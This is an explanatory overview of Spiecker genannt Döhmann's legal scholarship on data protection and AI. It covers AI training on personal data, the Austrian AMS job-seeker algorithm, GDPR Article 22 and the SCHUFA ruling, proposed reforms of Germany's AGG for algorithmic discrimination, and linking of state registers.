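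German courts have so far been lenient. In summary proceedings in May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. It accepted Meta's reliance on legitimate interest, partly because users could object or make their posts private. That reasoning is less convincing for the woman on the forum, who has no account with the company that copied her post.

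### The Leopoldina paper on generative AI

In *Generative AI* (2024), the philosopher Judith Simon, Spiecker and the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg treat the use of such data as a question of power. The paper appeared in a Leopoldina discussion series that does not present the academy's position or necessarily a consensus among the authors, so it is unclear from the paper which points are Spiecker's.

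The group argues that companies and the state can use what they know about people against them, through manipulative design, one-sided contracts or barriers to public services. AI widens the gap between those who assess people and the people they assess. People cannot protect themselves because they do not know what others conclude from their behaviour, and the group thinks this affects marginalised people most. These arguments are close to those in Spiecker's 2020 essay. The group adds that the people whose data make AI possible should share in its opportunities as well as its risks, but it knows of no convincing way to arrange this.

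They also ask who should decide how data is used. The paper refers to copyright holders, while the Leopoldina's own summary, *Discussion Paper on the responsible development and use of generative AI*, refers to users in general. The difference would matter to the woman on the forum, since a short post may not be original enough for copyright.

Power over AI also comes from dependence. Many products rely on the same few underlying models, so one error or bias can appear in all of them, and customers often cannot see which model they are using. A model's owner can also restrict access. Simon and colleagues cite AlphaFold 3, a tool for research on proteins, whose source code Google DeepMind withheld in May 2024. The company chose to release the code for academic use that November. Open models would reduce this dependence and let outsiders check the models, but they would also help people who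 want to produce fake news. Data protection sometimes limits openness, because developers may not be allowed to publish training data that contain personal information.

The group also expects little from software that explains AI decisions afterwards. A bank could combine a discriminatory lending model with a second program that produces harmless-sounding reasons for each rejection. Where reasons are essential, the group recommends models simple enough for people to read directly, such as decision trees, even if they perform less well. It concludes that the AI Act, the GDPR and other laws address many of these risks insufficiently or not at all.

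### Search engines and social media

Spiecker studied the power of platforms long before chatbots. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case brought by Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer. A Google search for his name led to a 1998 newspaper announcement suggesting he had been in financial trouble. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court held that a search engine processes personal data when it lists pages containing such data. EU law applied because Google had a Spanish branch that sold advertising aimed at people in Spain. Since then, people have been able to demand that a search engine remove certain results for their name, even if the original page is lawful and stays online.

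The day after the judgment, Spiecker gave an interview headlined "Der EuGH erfindet sich gerade neu" ("the Court of Justice is reinventing itself"). Spiecker genannt Döhmann (2015) then analysed the case in the *Common Market Law Review* as "a new framework for information markets". The judgment fits well with her view of data protection as a limit on power. Each fact about Costeja González was already public, but Google made them available together to anyone who searched for his name, and the court held Google responsible for doing so.

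The judgment also gave Google a new kind of power, because the company now decides first whether a person's privacy outweighs the public's interest in finding a page. A critique on Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law, objects that website operators have no equal say in this decision, although a removal can make them practically invisible, and that the court gave privacy priority in principle. On this view, the court was right to bind search engines by law, but its judgment is a poor way to contain Google. The remedy is also hard to apply to language models, because they have no equivalent of a link that a search engine can remove without changing anything else.

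Spiecker's later work on platforms, most of it written in large groups, deals with public debate and with children. With 18 others, she wrote *Digitalisierung und Demokratie* (2021), a statement by the Leopoldina, acatech and the union of German academies. She also co-wrote the Leopoldina's 2025 discussion paper on social media and the mental health of children and adolescents. That paper applies the precautionary principle because research has not settled how much of the harm social media cause. It recommends no accounts for children under 13, parental consent up to 15, and no personalised advertising or features such as endless scrolling for anyone under 18. These limits would reduce what platforms can do with young people's data, but an age limit requires age checks, which can become a reason to collect data from everyone.

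### Data protection as one right among several

Many lawyers and companies see data protection as one interest that legislators must weigh against others, including innovation. The GDPR supports them up to a point, since its recitals state that the right is not absolute. Critics of a strict reading argue that small training sets make AI less accurate and less safe, and can make it less fair, because a model trained on data from few people in a minority will make more mistakes about that minority. They also fear that European companies will fall behind.

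Ralf Poscher, a German scholar of public law, questions the right to data protection itself in a 2022 chapter. He argues that AI cannot provide the transparency that data protection traditionally demands, so lawyers should give up the idea that every use of personal data affects a fundamental right. They should instead look at how a system behaves, what risks it creates and whether it violates other rights, such as liberty or equality.

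Poscher's approach handles the long index fingers better than the GDPR does, because the test is directly whether the employer treats divorced people unequally. It protects the woman on the forum less well. Training on her post would not concern her rights until some system put her at a disadvantage, and she would then have to notice this and prove it, which Spiecker considers unrealistic for most people. Spiecker and Poscher disagree mainly about when legal control should begin. If it begins only when harm occurs, someone other than the victim has to look for the harm, and Spiecker's reversed burden of proof would be useful under Poscher's approach too.

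### The dispute over a general permission

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a rule on AI training to the GDPR, as part of a second "omnibus" law on data. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Datenschützer warnen vor Pauschalerlaubnis für KI-Training* that Cyprus, which chaired the member states' negotiations in the first half of 2026, deleted the rule. Ireland then took over the chair and restored it in a compromise text of 3 September. The text would generally allow companies to rely on a legitimate interest when they train AI on personal data. Germany had supported this to help European AI companies.

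The European Data Protection Board had already said that training without consent can be lawful, so the dispute is about whether companies must justify it case by case. The legal scholar Paulina Jo Pesch doubts that they could, because nobody can say exactly what happens to the data inside a model or where they will reappear. The privacy organisation noyb warns that the Irish text would remove the case-by-case assessment. Its chairman, Max Schrems, calls this a "digital expropriation" of Europeans and finds it absurd to give a high-risk technology more freedom than an ordinary database. He also objects that the rule does not distinguish between purposes, so it could cover AI for disinformation as well as for medicine.

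The Commission's original proposal was narrower than these warnings suggest. It still let a person's interests override the company's in a particular case, and it gave everyone an unconditional right to object to the training. That right does little for people who do not know that a company has their data.

The two sides also disagree about who would benefit. Germany expects the rule to help European companies catch up, while Schrems expects most of the gains to go to large technology companies that have already collected enormous amounts of data. A start-up would get the same permission as Meta but would still lack access to the posts of Meta's users.

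## When may an algorithm decide about a person, according to Spiecker?

In 2018 Austria's public employment service, the AMS, was preparing to use software to sort unemployed people by their chances of finding work. It planned to spend most of its support on people with middling chances because it expected the money to have the most effect there. In *Können Algorithmen diskriminieren?* ("Can algorithms discriminate?"), Fröhlich and Spiecker genannt Döhmann (2018) used the plan to ask what the law can do about such systems.

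### The Austrian job-centre algorithm

The software compared each job seeker with earlier ones who had similar characteristics, such as age, sex, education and work history. It put people in the top group if they had at least a 66% chance of working for three of the next seven months. It put them in the bottom group if they had less than a 25% chance of working for six months in the next two years, and everyone else in the middle group. The model rated women lower than men, and women with care duties lower still. It did not lower the rating of men with care duties, because the developers had found no statistical effect on men's chances.

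Under the weights in a sample formula that the developers published, a man with a 68% chance belongs to the top group. A woman with the same record gets about 65%, or 61% if she has care duties, which puts her in the middle group, where she would receive more support. At the lower boundary, a similar deduction would move a woman from the middle group to the bottom one, and she would lose support.

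Fröhlich and Spiecker object to the negative rating itself, regardless of how much support women receive. They blame the authority that uses the algorithm rather than the algorithm. The head of the AMS had argued that the model only showed disadvantages women already face, and that an agency cannot offset disadvantages it ignores. Fröhlich and Spiecker accept that such statistics can help an agency use its money well. But a rating can also be self-fulfilling, because a person who gets no training due to poor prospects ends up with worse ones.

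Bans on discrimination do not cover the rating, because they apply only once an authority or company treats someone worse. Fröhlich and Spiecker genannt Döhmann therefore turn to informational self-determination, which in their view gives people a say in the picture that others form of them. The AMS based this picture on other people's data. To correct it, a woman would have to show that she differed from the average, without knowing how the software had weighed her details.

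They also expect caseworkers to follow the computer and support women only in exceptional cases. That might happen in the bottom group, but the prediction does not fit the middle group, which was to receive most of the support.

Fröhlich and Spiecker suggest that the constitutional duty to promote equality between women and men could justify banning statistical analysis in especially sensitive areas. The ban might have to cover proxies for sex, such as part-time work. They acknowledge the dilemma that a ban would also hide disadvantages from the agency that is supposed to offset them. The agency could avoid part of this dilemma by using group statistics to plan its courses and budget, but not to rate individuals.

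The AMS tested the software but postponed the full launch. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the system because it lacked a sufficient legal basis. A court lifted the ban that December, and the authority appealed.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. Such a decision is still allowed if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law permits it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human step in, and can put their case and contest the decision. In *Digitaler Wandel*, a speech to German women lawyers, Spiecker gen. Döhmann (2019) called these exceptions "windelweich", roughly "limp".

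Lawyers disagree about the word "solely". On a narrow reading, a decision falls outside Article 22 if a human formally makes it. Fröhlich and Spiecker thought in 2018 that Article 22 would hardly help Austrian job seekers, because a caseworker had the last word. On a broader reading, a decision falls outside Article 22 only if the human really assesses the case and can depart from the computer's result.

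Spiecker co-edited two GDPR commentaries, but the University of Cologne's publication list does not show her as the author of the entry on Article 22 in either. Philip Scholz wrote the entry in the German one. He takes the broader view, under which a person who merely confirms the computer's result does not make it a human decision.

The EU's Court of Justice approached the problem differently in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the calculation secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no remedy, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan. The court let the German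 judges decide whether German law contained a valid exception, but seriously doubted that it did.

Two weeks later Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied this reasoning to the AMS. It sent the case back to the lower court to determine how strongly caseworkers would rely on the rating. Article 22 may therefore protect job seekers better than Fröhlich and Spiecker expected. A bank or authority can still argue that a score is only one of several factors, and an outsider will find that hard to disprove.

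The judgment also moves legal control to an earlier stage. Fröhlich (2024) divides algorithmic decisions into three phases in *Diskriminierungsrisiken algorithmischer Entscheidungsprozesse*, a doctoral thesis for which Spiecker was the first examiner. Developers first build a model from data, someone then applies it to a person, and finally someone acts on the result. Fröhlich argues that anti-discrimination law governs only the last phase, while data protection law already applies to the first two. After the SCHUFA judgment, a result from the second phase can count as a decision.

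In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian customer could demand an understandable explanation of how an automated credit check had used her data. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract for €10 a month because of the check. The company could, for example, show how different data would have changed the result, but a formula is not enough. If the credit agency invokes trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to an authority or court, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

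The European Commission wants to loosen Article 22. Its November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR states that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Lenders could then rely on the contract exception more easily.

### How the AGG deals with algorithms

Spiecker's most detailed proposals on algorithmic decisions are in *Automatisch benachteiligt* ("automatically disadvantaged"), a legal opinion written with fellow law professor Emanuel Towfigh for Germany's federal anti-discrimination agency (Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh, 2023). It examines whether the AGG, Germany's general equal treatment act, is adequate for algorithmic decision systems. The AGG prohibits disadvantaging people because of race or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age or sexual identity, mainly at work and in many everyday contracts.

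Software can discriminate without any of this information, as in the example of the index fingers. A hiring program that prefers CVs without gaps disadvantages women, because they interrupt their careers for pregnancy and parental leave more often than men. Courts treat the use of such a substitute as direct discrimination if it is inseparable from the protected characteristic, as pregnancy is from sex. If the connection is looser, it is usually indirect discrimination, which an employer can justify with a legitimate aim and proportionate means.

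Spiecker and Towfigh reject some lawyers' proposal for a separate legal category of discrimination by algorithms, defined by its technical causes. They argue that claimants would have to understand the technology even better than they do now, and that the definition would soon be out of date.

They also insist that a correlation does not justify direct discrimination. In their hypothetical example, data show that applicants who pay church tax are more productive. An employer who prefers these applicants would have to show that this productivity is essential to the job and that its link to paying church tax is causal. They are more lenient about indirect discrimination. They think a system that is suitable for its purpose will usually count as necessary too, since the employer uses it precisely because it outperforms human judgment. This seems too generous to employers, since another model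 might predict job performance equally well and reject fewer women.

### Where the AGG leaves gaps

If the hiring program rejects a woman who took two years of parental leave, she can sue the employer, but the employer may have bought the program and know little about its data. The AGG does not bind the developer. She can also recover her financial loss only if the employer was at fault, and most legal scholars think this condition makes the deterrent too weak under EU law.

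She then has to prove her case. Under the AGG, if a claimant presents indications of discrimination, the employer must prove that none took place. A job advertisement for "young men" would be such an indication, but this woman has only a standard rejection. She must also act within two months of learning about the disadvantage.

The anti-discrimination agency cannot inspect the program for her either. With her consent it may ask the company for a statement, but a private company can refuse. Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh add that many people will sensibly decide not to sue, since the cost is high and the likely compensation low. Some victims never learn that they were discriminated against. If a platform shows an advertisement for lorry drivers mainly to men, the women who would have applied had they seen it do not even receive a rejection.

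### The proposed reforms

The most far-reaching proposal would write the reversed burden of proof from Spiecker's 2020 essay into the AGG. Once a claimant showed that a company had used an algorithmic system, the burden would shift to the company. The expert commission on which Spiecker sat had already recommended this for working life in the *Third Gender Equality Report* (2021), which covered how digitalisation affects women and men. Spiecker and Towfigh also want companies to disclose that they use such a system, because many claimants could not otherwise prove its use.

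They discuss a milder version in which the law would presume that a certified system is fair. They are sceptical because this presumption would be only as reliable as the certificate. They think a company that cannot explain its system can choose a different system.

The proposal has a weakness that they do not discuss. Their definition includes simple programs with fixed rules, so an employer who uses a basic points system would bear the burden of proof, while one who relies on gut feeling would not. Some employers might return to human selection, which can be just as discriminatory and leaves fewer records.

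Spiecker and Towfigh also want to add "relationships" to the list of protected characteristics. They cite an American program that estimated whether offenders would reoffend, based partly on drug use, crime and gang membership among their relatives, friends and neighbours. The new characteristic would apply even if these people belonged to no protected group. Spiecker and Towfigh welcome its openness, but almost every score judges a person by comparison with others, so courts would have to decide case by case which scores are justified, and companies could hardly predict the outcome.

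The third major proposal would let recognised associations and the agency itself sue without an individual victim. Critics object that the state would take sides in a dispute between private parties and give one of them a professional ally. Spiecker and Towfigh answer that the agency is largely independent and that individuals can hardly enforce the law against algorithms. They admit that this would be a big step for German law and would require far more staff. Under their proposal, only associations, not the agency, could bring a particular victim's claim in their own name.

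The other proposals are more technical.

| Proposal | Reason | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the AGG to developers and service providers | Employers often cannot influence the system | Many companies may share responsibility for one result |
| Cover consumer contracts whose terms depend on scoring or profiling | The AGG covers only certain areas of life | Covering every use of algorithms would not fit this structure |
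| Name algorithmic systems in the definition of indirect discrimination | It is unclear whether they count as "procedures" | The technology changes quickly |
| Judge proportionality by how prone a system is to discriminate | Companies gain a reason to use better data | It works only if companies bear the burden of proof |
| Give the agency access to algorithms and data | Private companies can refuse to answer | Trade secrets require confidentiality rules |
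| Make companies attend conciliation if a victim requests it | Few would come voluntarily | Both sides must still accept the result |
| Create public supervision of algorithmic discrimination | Data protection authorities check the processing of data, not the software's bias | The authority needs expertise and access to source code |
| Require certification by state-accredited bodies | Self-assessment is too weak | Large companies may shape the standards |

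EU law set the timetable for reforming the AGG in 2026. Two directives of 2024 gave member states until 19 June 2026 to strengthen bodies such as the German agency. These bodies must be able to look into suspected discrimination, offer conciliation and take part in court cases. But each member state may choose whether its bodies sue in their own name, sue on behalf of victims or only support a victim's case. Germany can therefore comply without creating the independent right to sue that Spiecker and Towfigh recommend.

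### When the state uses algorithms

Fundamental rights bind the state directly, while private companies mostly owe equal treatment under statutes such as the AGG. In her 2019 speech, Spiecker gen. Döhmann mentioned police forces that use forecasts to decide where to send officers. She imagined similar systems for nursery places, expensive medicines and fines. A pedestrian who likes to cross at a red light might be fined €1,000 because the software has calculated that a smaller fine would not deter them.

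The first constitutional limit is legality, which means the state needs a statute before it interferes with people's rights. Under Germany's general law on administrative procedure, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of assessment. Software that only prepares a decision for an official falls outside this rule, although the official may simply adopt its result.

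In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down rules in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police analyse large linked collections of data. The court found that the rules did not require a sufficiently specific danger. It relied on informational self-determination, the right that Fröhlich and Spiecker had used against the AMS rating.

Authorities must also give reasons, and courts must be able to review them. Spiecker points out that nobody can tell from a decision which information went into it. A letter may give a plausible reason for refusing a benefit even if a faulty score led to the refusal. A court that sees only the letter cannot check whether the authority used outdated data or put the person in the wrong group. Spiecker concludes that the law needs separate rules for the information and for the decision.

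Equal treatment requires more than applying the same formula to everyone. Fröhlich and Spiecker argue that a welfare state must do justice to the individual and, where necessary, decide against what past statistics suggest. The official must therefore do more than sign the computer's proposal. An official who has five minutes for each case and must justify every departure from the proposal will rarely depart from it.

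Spiecker discusses state use more systematically in a chapter on digitalisation and AI in the *Handbuch des Staatsrechts* (2023), a standard work on German constitutional law. According to the references in the AGG opinion, the chapter covers the state's uses of algorithms and "chilling effects" of the kind the census judgment described.

### Linking the state's registers

An algorithm can assess people more comprehensively if the state can combine the data its offices hold about them. In 2020 Spiecker, the computer scientist Christoph Sorge and the administrative scientist Jörn von Lucke wrote an opinion on a government bill to link public registers. The bill made the tax number a common identifier for dozens of registers, so that citizens would not have to submit the same documents repeatedly. The Constitutional Court had warned in its 1983 census judgment that a single number for all registers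 would be a decisive step towards recording a citizen's whole personality.

The opinion's title refers to "workable alternatives" that comply with data protection law. Austria, for example, gives each area of government a different number for the same person. The tax office and the health authorities can still exchange data through a controlled procedure, but neither can simply match its files with the other's. The Bundestag nevertheless passed the law with the tax number in 2021, adding safeguards such as a website where people can see which authorities have exchanged their data. Separate numbers make unauthorised transfers harder, whereas the website helps people discover transfers afterwards.

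### New rights or old ones?

In 2016, some German politicians, writers and academics who wanted new digital rights proposed a European charter that included a right not to be the object of important automated decisions. Spiecker raises the question of whether a new charter is needed in an essay titled "Digitalization and Constitution – in Need for a New Charter?". She also wrote a handbook chapter on the fundamental rights of digitalisation (2022).

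Her other writings favour a stronger reading of existing rights, together with new statutes. The 2018 essay derives its limits on algorithms from informational self-determination and the equality clauses. In 2019 she complained that the equality clauses were still too abstract for digital cases, but asked for legislation on information, procedure and results rather than a longer list of rights. The AGG opinion likewise favours statutes over applying the constitution directly to private companies, partly because the Constitutional Court can still review statutes.

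The line between old and new rights is blurred, however. In 2008 the Constitutional Court derived a right to the confidentiality and integrity of IT systems from the existing right of personality. Spiecker cites that decision with approval and summarises it as "my smartphone is my castle".
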